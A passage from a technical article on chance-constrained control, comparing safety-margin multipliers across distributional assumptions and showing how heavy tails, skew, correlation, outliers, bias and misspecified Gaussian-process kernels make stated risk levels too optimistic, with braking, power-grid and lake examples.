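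A *unimodal* distribution has a single peak, and its density falls on both sides. This rules out an isolated cluster of large errors. For a distribution that is both symmetric and unimodal, the worst case is an error that is exactly zero most of the time and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere between $-c$ and $c$. For the variance to be 1, the error must be nonzero with probability $3/c^2$, so

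$$\Pr[z > k] = \frac{3}{c^2}\cdot\frac{c-k}{2c}.$$

This is largest at $c = 1.5k$, where it equals $2/(9k^2)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the multiplier is 4.71, and the worst-case error is zero 94% of the time and otherwise spread evenly between −7.07 and 7.07.

For a unimodal distribution, even a skewed one, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality says that the probability of a value at least $k$ standard deviations from the mean on a given side is at most $4/(9(1+k^2))$ when $k$ is at least $\sqrt{5/3}$. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Arbitrarily Disturbed LTI Systems* (2023) uses this bound for collision avoidance by requiring the mean distance between two moving objects to exceed the allowed minimum by a multiple of the distance's standard deviation.

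*Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues, 2015) compares most of these multipliers for power grids. The formulas below hold for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/6, and the last column applies them to the braking example.

| What the designer assumes | Formula for $k$ | $k$ for 5% | $k$ for 1% | $k$ for 0.1% | Braking for 1% |
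|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$ | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 2.19 |
| Symmetric and unimodal | $\sqrt{2/(9\varepsilon)}$ | 2.11 | 4.71 | 14.9 | 3.33 |
| Unimodal | $\sqrt{4/(9\varepsilon) - 1}$ | 2.81 | 6.59 | 21.1 | 5.13 |
| Symmetric | $1/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ | 3.16 | 7.07 | 22.4 | 5.92 |
| Any shape | $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ | 4.36 | 9.95 | 31.6 | about 300 |

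At 5%, assuming only symmetry and a single peak gives a slightly larger multiplier than assuming a Gaussian. At 0.1%, every multiplier except the Gaussian one is above 10, the value at which no amount of braking satisfies the constraint in this example. The designer therefore cannot guarantee the 0.1% target without knowing more about the distribution's shape.

These assumptions concern the safety quantity, which is a weighted sum of errors. A sum of symmetric errors is symmetric if the errors are independent, but a sum of unimodal errors can have two peaks even if they are independent. Suppose each of two independent errors is zero half the time and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Their sum has one peak at 0 and another just below 1, because the density rises between 0 and 1 and then drops sharply.

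A designer can instead assume that the whole vector of coefficients is unimodal in a generalised sense. *The Value of Including Unimodality Information in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* (2018) describes an exact version of the chance constraint under this assumption, which consists of infinitely many cone constraints. According to Küçükyavuz and Jiang, one cone constraint is enough if the distribution's peak is at its mean.

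Known limits on the errors also help. If the errors are independent with mean zero and coefficient $i$ is never off by more than $l_i$, Madani and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to obtain the cone constraint

$$\mu^\top a + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\;\|La\| \le b,$$

where $L$ is a diagonal matrix of the limits. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the factor is 3.03, but it multiplies the largest possible errors instead of the standard deviations. If neither error in the braking example can exceed two standard deviations, this constraint requires a braking of 4.48. Planning for the worst case requires only 2.38 and rules out failure entirely. Hoeffding's inequality becomes useful when many errors contribute. With $n$ equally weighted errors the worst case grows in proportion to $n$ and the Hoeffding margin only in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so at 1% the latter is smaller from ten errors upwards.

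### The Gaussian margin under a heavy tail

The multipliers above protect against the worst distribution of each type, which real errors are unlikely to follow. A Student-t distribution is a more realistic test. It is bell-shaped, but its tails fall as a power of the error, set by a parameter called the *degrees of freedom*. With 3 degrees of freedom, doubling a large error threshold makes errors beyond it about eight times rarer. Roald and colleagues cite evidence that minute-to-minute changes in wind power in central Europe follow a Student-t distribution.

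The variance with 3 degrees of freedom is 3, so dividing by $\sqrt3$ gives an error with variance 1. Its tail probability has a simple formula:

$$\Pr[z > k] = \frac12 - \frac1\pi\left(\arctan k + \frac{k}{1+k^2}\right).$$

Inserting the Gaussian multipliers gives the real violation probabilities:

| Target | Gaussian multiplier | Real violation probability | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
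| 10% | 1.28 | 5.7% | 0.95 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.3% | 1.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.4% | 2.62 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.64% | 5.90 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.19% | 59.6 |

For this distribution, the Gaussian margin is wider than necessary when the target violation probability is above about 1.8% and too narrow when it is below. A few very large errors account for much of the variance, so moderately large errors are rarer than under a Gaussian with the same variance. At a 5% target, assuming a Gaussian sacrifices a little performance. At a target of one in a million, violations are about 1,900 times as frequent as intended.

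If the two errors in the braking example jointly follow this distribution, the braking needed to meet the 1% requirement rises only from 2.19 to 2.30, but the braking needed to meet the 0.1% requirement rises from 2.49 to 4.29.

Strict targets are also sensitive to small errors of any kind in the assumed distribution. If the designer knows only that the assumed probability of any event is wrong by at most half a percentage point, the controller must plan for a risk of at most 0.5% to guarantee a true risk of at most 1%, and it cannot guarantee 0.1%. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) finds that, for several common measures of distance between distributions, the risk a controller may plan for falls rapidly as the target becomes stricter.

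The paper proposes limiting the ratio between the true and the assumed probability density instead. If the true density is nowhere more than twice the assumed one, designing for half the target violation probability always meets the target. For a Gaussian with a 0.1% target, this raises the multiplier only from 3.09 to 3.29. But no such limit exists if the designer assumes a Gaussian and the true distribution is Student-t, because the density ratio grows without bound in the tail.

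### One quantile for every direction

The multiplier from a known distribution of $z$ is constant only if $z$ has the same distribution at every action, which is generally not the case. For example, braking harder gives more weight to the brake error, so if that error has a heavier tail than the speed error, the tail of $z$ gets heavier too.

*Elliptical* distributions avoid this problem. The distribution of $\theta$ is elliptical if rotating the standardised errors $\xi = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\theta - \mu)$ does not change their distribution. The error in the safety quantity is

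$$\theta^\top a - m = \xi^\top\Sigma^{1/2}a = s\,(\xi^\top v),$$

where $v$ is the vector $\Sigma^{1/2}a$ scaled to length 1. Since rotations make no difference, $\xi^\top v$ has the same distribution for every direction $v$, and a single quantile serves as the multiplier for every action. This explains the result Henrion gave for multivariate Student's t. Madani and colleagues prove the complex version and list other members of the family, including the Laplace and Cauchy distributions.

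A multivariate Student-t error is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a single random factor shared by all the coefficients. The errors therefore tend to be large together even when they are uncorrelated, as when bad weather makes several sensors less accurate at the same time. In regression, if the noise variance is unknown and the designer gives it the usual prior, the posterior of the coefficients is multivariate Student-t instead of Gaussian. With ten degrees of freedom, the exact 1% multiplier is 2.76, and the margin is computed from the distribution's scale matrix instead of its covariance.

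### Averaging helps the centre more than the tail

Independent Student-t errors are not jointly elliptical, because their sum is closer to a Gaussian than each error is alone. The standardised sum of many independent errors with the same finite variance approaches a Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. An engineer might therefore expect the Gaussian margin to work well whenever many small errors contribute.

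A *characteristic function*, which is the Fourier transform of a probability distribution, makes it possible to check this exactly. For a sum of independent errors, it is the product of the individual ones. The Student-t error above has the characteristic function $(1+|t|)e^{-|t|}$, so the sum of $n$ such errors, divided by $\sqrt n$ to keep the variance at 1, has

$$\varphi_n(t) = \left(1 + \frac{|t|}{\sqrt n}\right)^{n} e^{-\sqrt n\,|t|}.$$

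For a symmetric error, an integral turns this back into a probability:

$$\Pr[z > k] = \frac12 - \frac1\pi\int_0^\infty \frac{\sin(kt)}{t}\,\varphi_n(t)\,dt.$$

With ten errors, the Gaussian margin for a 5% target gives an actual violation probability of 4.1%, compared with 3.3% for a single error. For a 1% target, the probability is 1.2% with ten errors and 1.4% with one, and 1.2% is close enough to the target for many purposes. But with ten errors the probability is still 0.41% for a 0.1% target and 0.08% for a target of one in a million, which is about 800 times the target.

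Averaging has little effect on the far tail because one very large error is enough to cause a violation there, and more errors mean more chances of one. The standardised sum of $n$ errors exceeds a large $k$ when a single error exceeds about $k\sqrt n$. Each error does so with a probability proportional to $1/(k\sqrt n)^3$, so the probability that any of the $n$ errors does is proportional to $n/(k\sqrt n)^3 = 1/(\sqrt n\,k^3)$. Averaging a hundred errors therefore reduces the far-tail probability only to about a tenth of its value for a single error.

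Roald and colleagues found this pattern for a loose target. They assigned 2,207 sets of forecast errors from the Austrian grid to a simulated grid with 118 nodes and allowed each line and generator to violate its limits 10% of the time. A statistical test rejected the Gaussian distribution for most of the constraints. But the Gaussian margin kept the violation rate below 11% for every constraint, and the rate averaged less than 10% over the constraints that were at their limits. The multiplier for symmetric unimodal distributions gave an average rate of 7%, the one for unimodal distributions 3% and the one for any distribution 0.25%, each at a higher generating cost.

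The mean and covariance came from the same data used to count violations, so only the assumed Gaussian shape could be wrong. The result supports the Gaussian margin for sums of many errors at a 10% target. At 0.1%, the same data would contain only about two violations per constraint, too few to test the margin.

Ying, Löfberg and Hansson (2026), in *A characteristic function framework for chance constraint programming*, use the inversion formula inside a controller. Their program calculates the exact probability for a proposed plan and how that probability changes with the plan, then passes both to a general nonlinear solver. This removes the need for a multiplier, but it requires independent errors with known distributions. The problem also loses its cone form, so the solver is not generally guaranteed to find the best plan.

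### Skewed errors

Ying and colleagues test their method on a simulated system of three connected lakes, which must neither flood nor run too low. Rainfall follows an exponential distribution, with many small amounts and a few very large ones. For a constraint that depends on a single rainfall amount, the Gaussian margin for a 1% target has a 3.6% chance of failing on the flood side. It never fails on the drought side, because rainfall cannot be less than zero, which is one standard deviation below the mean. The correct margins are 3.61 standard deviations for floods and 0.99 for drought.

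*Skewness* measures this asymmetry. It is the average cube of the standardised error, $\gamma$, which is zero for a Gaussian and 2 for an exponential distribution. Burnett and Boone (2026), in *Analytic Non-Gaussian Confidence Boundary Method for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Control*, use it to correct the margins for spacecraft manoeuvres. A spacecraft can coast for a long time without new measurements, and orbital motion then bends an initially Gaussian cloud of possible positions into the shape of a banana. Part of their correction comes from the Cornish–Fisher expansion, which replaces the multiplier $k$ with

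$$k + \frac{\gamma}{6}(k^2 - 1).$$

The correction works well for the earlier two-step example, whose final state is the square of a Gaussian coefficient. The skewness is 0.59, so the correction raises the multiplier from 2.33 to 2.76 and the limit from 1.98 to 2.16. The probability of exceeding the limit falls from 2.1% to 0.96%, close to the intended 1%.

When the skewness is stronger, the correction can make the margin too small. For exponential rainfall, it raises the flood multiplier to 3.80, slightly more than necessary. For drought, the correction has the opposite sign and lowers the multiplier to 0.86, so the margin fails 13% of the time. Burnett and Boone restrict their method to distributions that are only slightly non-Gaussian.

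The skewness of a safety quantity usually depends on the action too, because the action determines the weight of each skewed error. The corrected multiplier then changes with the action, so the constraint is no longer a cone constraint. A designer can restore the cone form by using the largest multiplier that any available action requires.

### When the variance is infinite

A Student-t distribution with two or fewer degrees of freedom has an infinite variance. The variance calculated from any finite set of measurements is still finite, but it does not converge as more data are collected, because rare, large errors keep increasing it. No margin can therefore be based on the true variance. Even the multiplier from Cantelli's inequality, which applies to distributions of any shape, gives no guarantee here, because the inequality assumes a finite variance.

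The quantiles are still finite, so a designer who knows the distribution can still set a margin. If the distribution is elliptical, a scale matrix replaces the covariance and the constraint keeps its cone form. For a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, the 1% multiplier is 6.96 times the scale. If the speed and brake errors jointly followed this distribution with scales of 0.2 and 0.1, a braking of 5.72 would meet the requirement.

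A designer who doesn't know the distribution can use the *mean absolute deviation*, $d$, which is the average distance from the mean and can be finite when the variance is not. Positive and negative errors balance, so the positive errors contribute $d/2$ to this average. The probability of an error above $r$ is therefore at most $d/(2r)$, and a margin of $d/(2\varepsilon)$ is sufficient. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) derives constraints with this margin. For a 1% target, the margin is $50d$. If the errors follow a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, this is 70.7 times the scale, about ten times the exact margin.

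The Cauchy distribution, which is Student's t with one degree of freedom, has no mean. The average of any number of independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error, so the average of a hundred measurements with Cauchy noise is no more accurate than one measurement, and a model fitted by averaging would not improve with more data.

### Correlated errors in one condition

If $n$ errors each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their sum has variance

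$$n + n(n-1)\rho.$$

The sum of ten unit-variance errors with pairwise correlation 0.3 has a variance of 37, so its standard deviation is 6.08. A designer who treats the errors as independent would use a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10} = 3.16$ and set a 1% margin of 7.36. That margin is only 1.21 true standard deviations, so the violation probability is 11% if the errors are jointly Gaussian. Using the full covariance matrix corrects this by widening the margin to 14.15.

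A much weaker correlation has the same effect when there are more errors. With a hundred errors and a correlation of 0.03 between each pair, the violation probability is 12%. A correlation that small is hard to detect in any one pair, because the sampling error of a correlation estimated from a thousand measurements is also about 0.03.

In other conditions, dropping the covariance makes the margin too wide, as it did after the earlier test braking.

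A designer who knows the variances but not the correlations can bound the standard deviation of the safety quantity by the sum of the individual standard deviations, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In the braking example, the margin becomes $2.326\,(0.2 + 0.1u)$ and the braking rises from 2.19 to 2.56. This margin is safe for any correlation if the errors are jointly Gaussian.

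Joint normality is harder to check than the shape of each error. In the earlier coin-toss example, each error was Gaussian but the pair was not jointly Gaussian, which raised the violation probability from 1% to 2.5%. The result is worse if errors cancel in ordinary conditions but add up in extreme ones. Let $\theta_1$ be a standard Gaussian, and let $\theta_2$ equal $-\theta_1$ when $\theta_1$ is between −1.54 and 1.54, and $\theta_1$ otherwise. Then $\theta_2$ is also a standard Gaussian, because the sign change only swaps equally likely values. The threshold 1.54 makes the covariance of the two errors zero.

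With the correct covariance matrix, the 1% limit for the sum is again 3.29. But the sum is $2\theta_1$ whenever $\theta_1$ is above 1.54, so it exceeds 3.29 whenever $\theta_1$ is above 1.645, which has a probability of 5%. The multiplier that holds for any distribution shape covers this case, but it makes the margin more than four times as wide. Separate histograms and the covariance matrix would look the same as for two independent Gaussians. A histogram of the sum would show the difference, because the sum is exactly zero 88% of the time and never falls between 0 and 3.08.

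## When the model or its stated uncertainty is wrong

The cone constraint needs a mean and a covariance, and the previous section assumed that both were correct. In practice, the designer estimates them from data, using assumptions about the noise, the features and the kernel. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the solver still returns an action, and its output doesn't show that the margin is too small.

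### A variance estimated from data

The regression formulas assume the noise variance is known. Usually the designer has to estimate it from the same measurements, and a low estimate makes the margin too narrow. With five independent Gaussian errors around a known mean, the estimated variance is less than half the true variance 22% of the time.

The exact Bayesian solution is the multivariate Student-t posterior from the previous section. It arises because averaging over the possible variances mixes narrow and wide Gaussians, and an inverse-gamma prior on the variance, which is conjugate (the posterior has the same form as the prior), gives it in closed form. With the usual uninformative prior, $N$ measurements and $d$ fitted coefficients leave $N - d$ degrees of freedom. The constraint keeps its cone form with a larger $k$:

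| Degrees of freedom | $k$ for 1% | Real violation probability with $k = 2.33$ | $k$ for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.36 | 3.4% | 5.89 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 2.1% | 4.14 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 1.3% | 3.39 |
| 100 | 2.36 | 1.1% | 3.17 |
| Known variance | 2.33 | 1% | 3.09 |

With five degrees of freedom and scales of 0.2 and 0.1, the braking required in the example rises from 2.19 to 2.61. The correction makes little difference with a hundred degrees of freedom.

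Several papers derive corrections from general inequalities instead, and these are much wider. Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments*, consider a machine with known dynamics and Gaussian process noise whose mean is zero and whose covariance is unknown. The controller calculates the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ from the $t$ disturbances it has seen so far. For a new disturbance $w$ with $n$ components, $w^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}w$ has the mean $tn/(t-n-1)$. Markov's inequality, which also underlies the proof of Cantelli's inequality, bounds the chance that it far exceeds this mean. To limit the violation probability to $\delta$, the controller keeps

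$$k = \sqrt{\frac{tn}{(t-n-1)\,\delta}}$$

sample standard deviations from every limit. With two components, 100 time steps and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 14.4. A version based on Chebyshev's inequality, which also uses the variance of $w^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}w$, gives 4.81. But for Gaussian noise the exact distribution of this quantity is known (it is Hotelling's), and it gives 3.12 for all linear conditions together. The extra width therefore comes from the inequalities and not from a lack of data.

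Priore and Oishi, in *Stochastic Optimal Control For Gaussian Disturbances with Unknown Mean and Variance*, also estimate the mean. Their bound assumes independent samples and a standardised error with a single peak, which they prove for Gaussian disturbances and at least four samples. Solving it for the multiplier gives

$$k = \frac{c\,\sqrt{N+1}}{\sqrt N - c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{4}{9\varepsilon} - 1}.$$

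As $N$ grows, $k$ approaches $c$, the earlier multiplier for unimodal distributions, which is 6.59 for a violation probability of 1%. With 1,000 samples, $k$ is 8.3. With 100, it is 19.4, compared with 2.39 from a Student-t calculation that assumes Gaussian disturbances. With fewer than 44 samples, no multiplier guarantees a violation probability of 1%, because the bound on that probability never falls below $4/(9(N+1))$.

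For model errors with any distribution, Comden and colleagues adjust the multiplier from Cantelli's inequality to account for errors in the sample mean and covariance. They assume that the samples are independent and that the model errors have known bounds. When the allowed probability of violating the constraint is 1%, the method needs at least 30 samples. Even with 10,000 samples, the adjusted margin is wider than the whole range of possible model errors, so planning for the worst case would be less restrictive. The method does better when a higher probability is allowed, and in a sports betting test they found it not much more conservative than its competitors.

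### A missing feature

Farokhi and colleagues suggest that a designer can treat unmodelled dynamics and parameter errors as part of the process noise. But their theorems assume that the noise is independent from step to step, and an error caused by a missing feature does not meet that assumption.

Suppose a controller estimates a constant force by averaging $N$ measurements with unit noise. The model leaves out a feature, and the average settles 0.1 below the true value. The standard deviation of the average is $1/\sqrt N$, so the 1% margin is $2.326/\sqrt N$. The true force lies above the stated bound with probability

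$$1 - \Phi\big(2.326 - 0.1\sqrt N\big).$$

| Measurements | Margin | Bias | Real violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.233 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 400 | 0.116 | 0.1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.1 | nearly 100% |

If the model's prediction error does not shrink as data accumulate, the constraint becomes less safe, because the safety margin still shrinks towards zero. An underestimated variance does less damage, because it makes the margin too small by a fixed factor.

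The harm from bias also depends on what else the margin covers. If the safety quantity includes fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1, the margin never falls below 2.326, and a bias of 0.1 raises the violation probability from 1% to only 1.3%. Bias matters most for machines with little noise and a lot of data.

A biased model can fit its training data well. Suppose the brakes in the earlier example fade under hard use, which adds $0.05u^2$ to the closing speed. The designer fits a straight line to measurements with braking spread evenly between 0 and 1. Within that range, the line is off by at most 0.008 m/s, far less than the sensor noise of 0.14 m/s, and detecting the curvature reliably would take more than 10,000 measurements. But at a braking of 2.2, the line underestimates the closing speed by 0.14 m/s. With 100 measurements, the true speed exceeds the stated 99% bound 25% of the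 time, and with 1,000 it almost always does.

Theory for Gaussian processes leads to the same conclusion. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) assumes that the true function differs by at most $\eta$ from a function that suits the kernel. The confidence bound then needs an extra term, $\eta\sqrt{N/\lambda}$, where $N$ is the number of measurements in the region and $\lambda$ is a regularisation constant that plays the role of the noise variance. This term multiplies a standard deviation that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\lambda/N}$, so the product stays near $\eta$ and the margin never falls below the bias. The designer must know $\eta$ to use the bound, but the training data may provide little information about it, as in the example of the fading brakes.

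### Training errors that persist

A robot that records its motion a hundred times a second collects many measurements during a single gust of wind. Suppose each error is $\rho$ times the previous one plus fresh noise, which is called first-order autocorrelation. Errors $j$ steps apart then have correlation $\rho^j$. For large $N$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(1 + 2\rho + 2\rho^2 + \dots\big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

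For $\rho = 0.9$ the last factor is 19, so a thousand measurements contain as much information about the mean as 53 independent ones. A program that assumes independence uses a standard deviation that is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$. Its 1% margin covers only 0.53 true standard deviations, so the actual violation probability is 30%. That probability is 9% for $\rho = 0.5$ and 43% for $\rho = 0.99$.

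More data does not change these percentages, because the true and the stated standard deviations shrink together. Sampling faster does not help either. Doubling the rate raises $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.95 and the factor from 19 to 38, which cancels the gain from twice as many measurements.

For the slope of a regression line, the factor also depends on the input's autocorrelation $\rho_u$. If the input has mean zero, the factor is roughly $(1+\rho\rho_u)/(1-\rho\rho_u)$. When $\rho$ and $\rho_u$ are both 0.9, the factor is 9.5 and the violation probability is 23%. If the input changes at random from one step to the next, $\rho_u$ is zero and the ordinary formula is correct for the slope, but not for the constant term. An engineer who can choose the test inputs can therefore avoid part of the problem by varying them quickly.

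The general remedy is to replace $\sigma_n^2 I$ in the regression formulas with the full noise covariance matrix. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* extends its bounds to correlated noise in a similar way, but the designer must supply a matrix that bounds the correlations.

### Outliers in the training data

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measured values, with weights that depend on the measurement locations but not on the values themselves. An error in one value therefore shifts the mean in proportion to the size of the error, however large, but the posterior variance does not change.

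In the earlier test with a braking of 2, the model predicted a closing speed of 0 and the sensor read 0.2 m/s, after which the required braking was 1.95. Suppose a fault makes the sensor read −1 m/s instead. The estimated closing speed without braking falls to 1.6 m/s, the estimated brake strength rises to 1.2, and the required braking drops to 1.14. At that braking, the estimates from the correct reading give a closing speed of 0.98 m/s, almost twice the limit.

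Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression*, measure sensitivity to a corrupted measurement by the divergence between the posteriors with and without the corrupted value. For standard Gaussian process regression, this divergence grows without limit as the corrupted value moves away from the correct one. Averaging many measurements reduces the effect, but a Gaussian process with a short length scale may rely on only a few nearby points.

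One remedy is to replace the Gaussian noise model with a Student-t. *Gaussian Process Regression with a Student-t Likelihood* (2011) explains that an outlier's influence then fades as it moves further from the other data. The posterior no longer has a closed form and must be approximated. *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (2022) finds that this noise model is only partly robust, and that full robustness requires even heavier tails. For a distant outlier $y$, the Student-t density with scale $\sigma$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom is proportional to $\sigma^\nu/|y|^{\nu+1}$, so the outlier no longer affects which regression line fits best, but the factor $\sigma^\nu$ still pushes the estimated noise scale up. This is the less harmful error for a safety margin because it makes the margin wider.

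Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, make the function itself Student-t distributed by placing a prior on the covariance. With a fixed kernel, the mean is the same as for a Gaussian process. The covariance after $n$ measurements is the Gaussian one multiplied by

$$\frac{\nu + q - 2}{\nu + n - 2}, \qquad q = (y - \phi)^\top K^{-1}(y - \phi),$$

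where $\phi$ contains the prior means and $K$ includes the noise. If the prior is right, $q$ is $n$ on average, so surprising data widen the margin and unsurprising data narrow it. But the outlier still pulls the mean just as far, and the same factor widens the margin everywhere. *The Elliptical Processes* (2020) points out that the noise in this model is uncorrelated but not independent. All the measurements share one random scale, which describes a day on which every sensor is noisy better than it describes a single fault.

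Altamirano and colleagues keep the closed form and give surprising measurements less weight. In effect, the noise variance of a measurement $y$ becomes

$$\sigma_n^2\left(1 + \frac{(y - m)^2}{c^2}\right),$$

where $m$ is the prior mean and $c$ sets how large a surprise has to be before it loses weight. They prove that the influence of a single outlier is then bounded. The table applies the three methods to the braking example, with five degrees of freedom for the Student-t process and $c^2 = 0.1$, the variance of the predicted reading:

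| Method | Braking after a reading of −1 m/s | Braking after a reading of +1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian regression | 1.14 | 2.85 |
| Student-t process | 1.36 | 3.58 |
| Reduced weight for surprises | 1.77 | 2.44 |

If −1 is a sensor fault, reducing its weight gives the safest result of the three. But a reading of +1 might be correct and mean that the brakes are weak, in which case the same rule leads to the least braking. No weighting based only on the size of the surprise can distinguish the two cases. A variant for time series, *Robust and Conjugate Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Processes* (2025), centres the weights on the latest prediction instead of the prior mean. It also fits the kernel's settings differently, because the usual likelihood is also sensitive to outliers.

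A designer can also keep the ordinary estimate and widen the bound. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* gives bounds with one term for what the data don't cover and another for the noise. The noise term is a multiple of the standard deviation that noise causes in the estimate. For a 99% probability of covering the noise at 1,000 grid points at once, the formulas give a multiplier of 5.1 if the noise's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and 447 if the designer knows only the noise's variance.

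### Wrong kernels and fitted hyperparameters

A kernel has settings called *hyperparameters*. One example is the *length scale*, the distance over which the function changes noticeably. Programs usually choose hyperparameters by maximising the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data averaged over all the functions that the kernel allows, and then treat the chosen values as exact. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes this as typical and keeps the hyperparameters fixed in its safety bounds. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that the search can end in a local maximum and that its result can depend on the starting point.

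An error in the length scale changes the safety margin. Take a squared exponential kernel with variance 1, $\kappa = e^{-(x-x')^2/(2l^2)}$, and one noiseless measurement. At a distance of 0.5 from the measurement, the posterior standard deviation is 0.47 if the length scale $l$ is 1, but only 0.25 if $l$ is 2. If the true value is 1 and the program uses 2, a constraint with a target violation probability of 1% has an actual violation probability of 12%.

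*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) explains why a Gaussian process's stated uncertainty is wrong most often when there is little data. Short and long length scales can explain the measurements about equally well, and the fitted value ignores the alternatives. The paper's method uses a posterior over the length scales to find a range that contains the true ones with probability $1-\delta$. It then uses the standard deviation for the shortest length scales in this range. If the original bound held with probability $1-\rho$ for known length scales, the new one holds with probability $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$.

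The proof assumes that the function is a draw from a Gaussian process with a kernel of the chosen family, so it allows for errors in the kernel's settings but not in the choice of family. Its multiplier contains the term $2\|y\|/\sigma_n$, where $\|y\|$ is the length of the vector of measurements and $\sigma_n$ is the noise standard deviation. For 100 measurements with a typical size of $10\sigma_n$, this term alone is 200. Capone and colleagues call the proved multipliers very high and use a small constant in their experiments, which therefore test the wider standard deviation without the guarantee. On robot-arm data, their bounds still missed at most 8% of the test values, while those of the ordinary fitted model missed at least 97%. Sensor noise in the test values may account for some of the misses.

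A wrong kernel family can cause overconfidence even with unlimited data. *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (Hadji and Szábo, 2019) studies a close approximation of the squared exponential kernel, writing the unknown function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency. The prior gives the size of wave $i$ the variance $a^{-1}e^{-i/a}$, where $a$ is a fitted parameter and larger values allow rougher functions. This variance falls exponentially with $i$, but in many functions of limited smoothness the waves shrink only as a power of $i$.

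Suppose $a = 5$ and the function's $i$th wave has size $i^{-3/2}$. The 50th wave is then 0.9 prior standard deviations, so the prior describes it well, but the 100th is 49. The 100th wave's size is only 0.001, which is too small to distinguish from noise without a very large amount of data, so the posterior still places almost all its probability near zero for that wave.

More data allow a larger $a$, but Hadji and Szábo prove that the fitted value remains too small. For every function in a broad class of this kind, the probability that the stated region contains the whole function tends to zero as the amount of data $n$ grows, even if the region is widened by a factor that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$. For much smoother functions, whose waves shrink exponentially, widening the region by a constant factor is enough.

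Two corrections provably work for large classes of less smooth functions: widening the region by a constant times $\log n$, or multiplying the fitted $a$ by $\log n$ and widening the region by a constant. The theorems concern an idealised model with continuous observations and the error over the whole function, so they do not directly give the violation probability at one state. But the problem also appeared in the paper's simulations of ordinary regression, where nominal 95% intervals at the function's peak contained the true value in at most 1% of runs.

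Kernels that allow rougher functions, such as the Matérn family, fit this class better but do not guarantee correct coverage. In a simulation from *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), a Matérn kernel's 95% intervals contained 74.5% of the test points.

Bounds for a fixed function have a similar weakness because they require a limit on the function's norm. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give an example where too low a limit produces intervals that miss the function and lead to an unsafe experiment. They estimate the limit by generating random functions that fit the data and taking one of the largest norms. This avoids guessing the limit, but their guarantee assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the generated functions' norms.

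### How an optimiser finds the errors

All these errors matter more when a program searches for the best action, because the actions that look best tend to be those whose risk the model underestimates most. If the posterior is correct, the search needs no larger multiplier, as explained earlier.

Suppose a controller compares 100 manoeuvres and wants the lowest value of some safety quantity. The true values are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the controller has measured each once with noise of standard deviation 1. The program wrongly uses a noise standard deviation of 0.5. After a measurement $y$, it calculates a mean of $0.8y$ and a standard deviation of 0.45 for the true value, while the correct values are $0.5y$ and 0.71. The true value exceeds the stated 99% bound 10% of the time for a manoeuvre picked at random, and about half the time for the manoeuvre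 with the lowest predicted value. With the correct noise standard deviation, both figures would be 1%.

An engineer who checked this model on randomly chosen manoeuvres would therefore measure a 10% violation rate and underestimate the risk of the manoeuvres the controller chooses by a factor of five.

A search can also leave the region where the model has data. A correct standard deviation grows with distance from the data, which makes remote actions hard to accept. If the length scale is too long or a feature is missing, the standard deviation grows too slowly, and an action far outside the data can score well on the objective and also appear safe. In the fading-brakes example, the data covered braking up to 1, but meeting the speed limit required braking of about 2, so the constraint itself pushed the controller to where the line was wrong.

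Exploration algorithms deliberately choose uncertain options. The method of Tokmak and colleagues considers options that it classifies as safe and that might improve performance or enlarge the safe region, and repeatedly tests the most uncertain of them. Many of these options lie near the edge of the stated safe region, where a slightly too narrow uncertainty interval can lead the method to classify an unsafe option as safe. Each test corrects the model near the tested point, but the method can next choose a point elsewhere, where the stated uncertainty is still too small.

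*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) plans the motion of a simulated spacecraft robot and treats the mismatch between the training data and the planned path as *covariate shift*, meaning that the distribution of states and actions changes but the function that links them to the outcome does not. It fits the dynamics with a regression method designed for this case. The resulting uncertainty estimates account for where the controller plans to go, but they still depend on having features that can describe the dynamics there.

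## Simulations in which the true system is known

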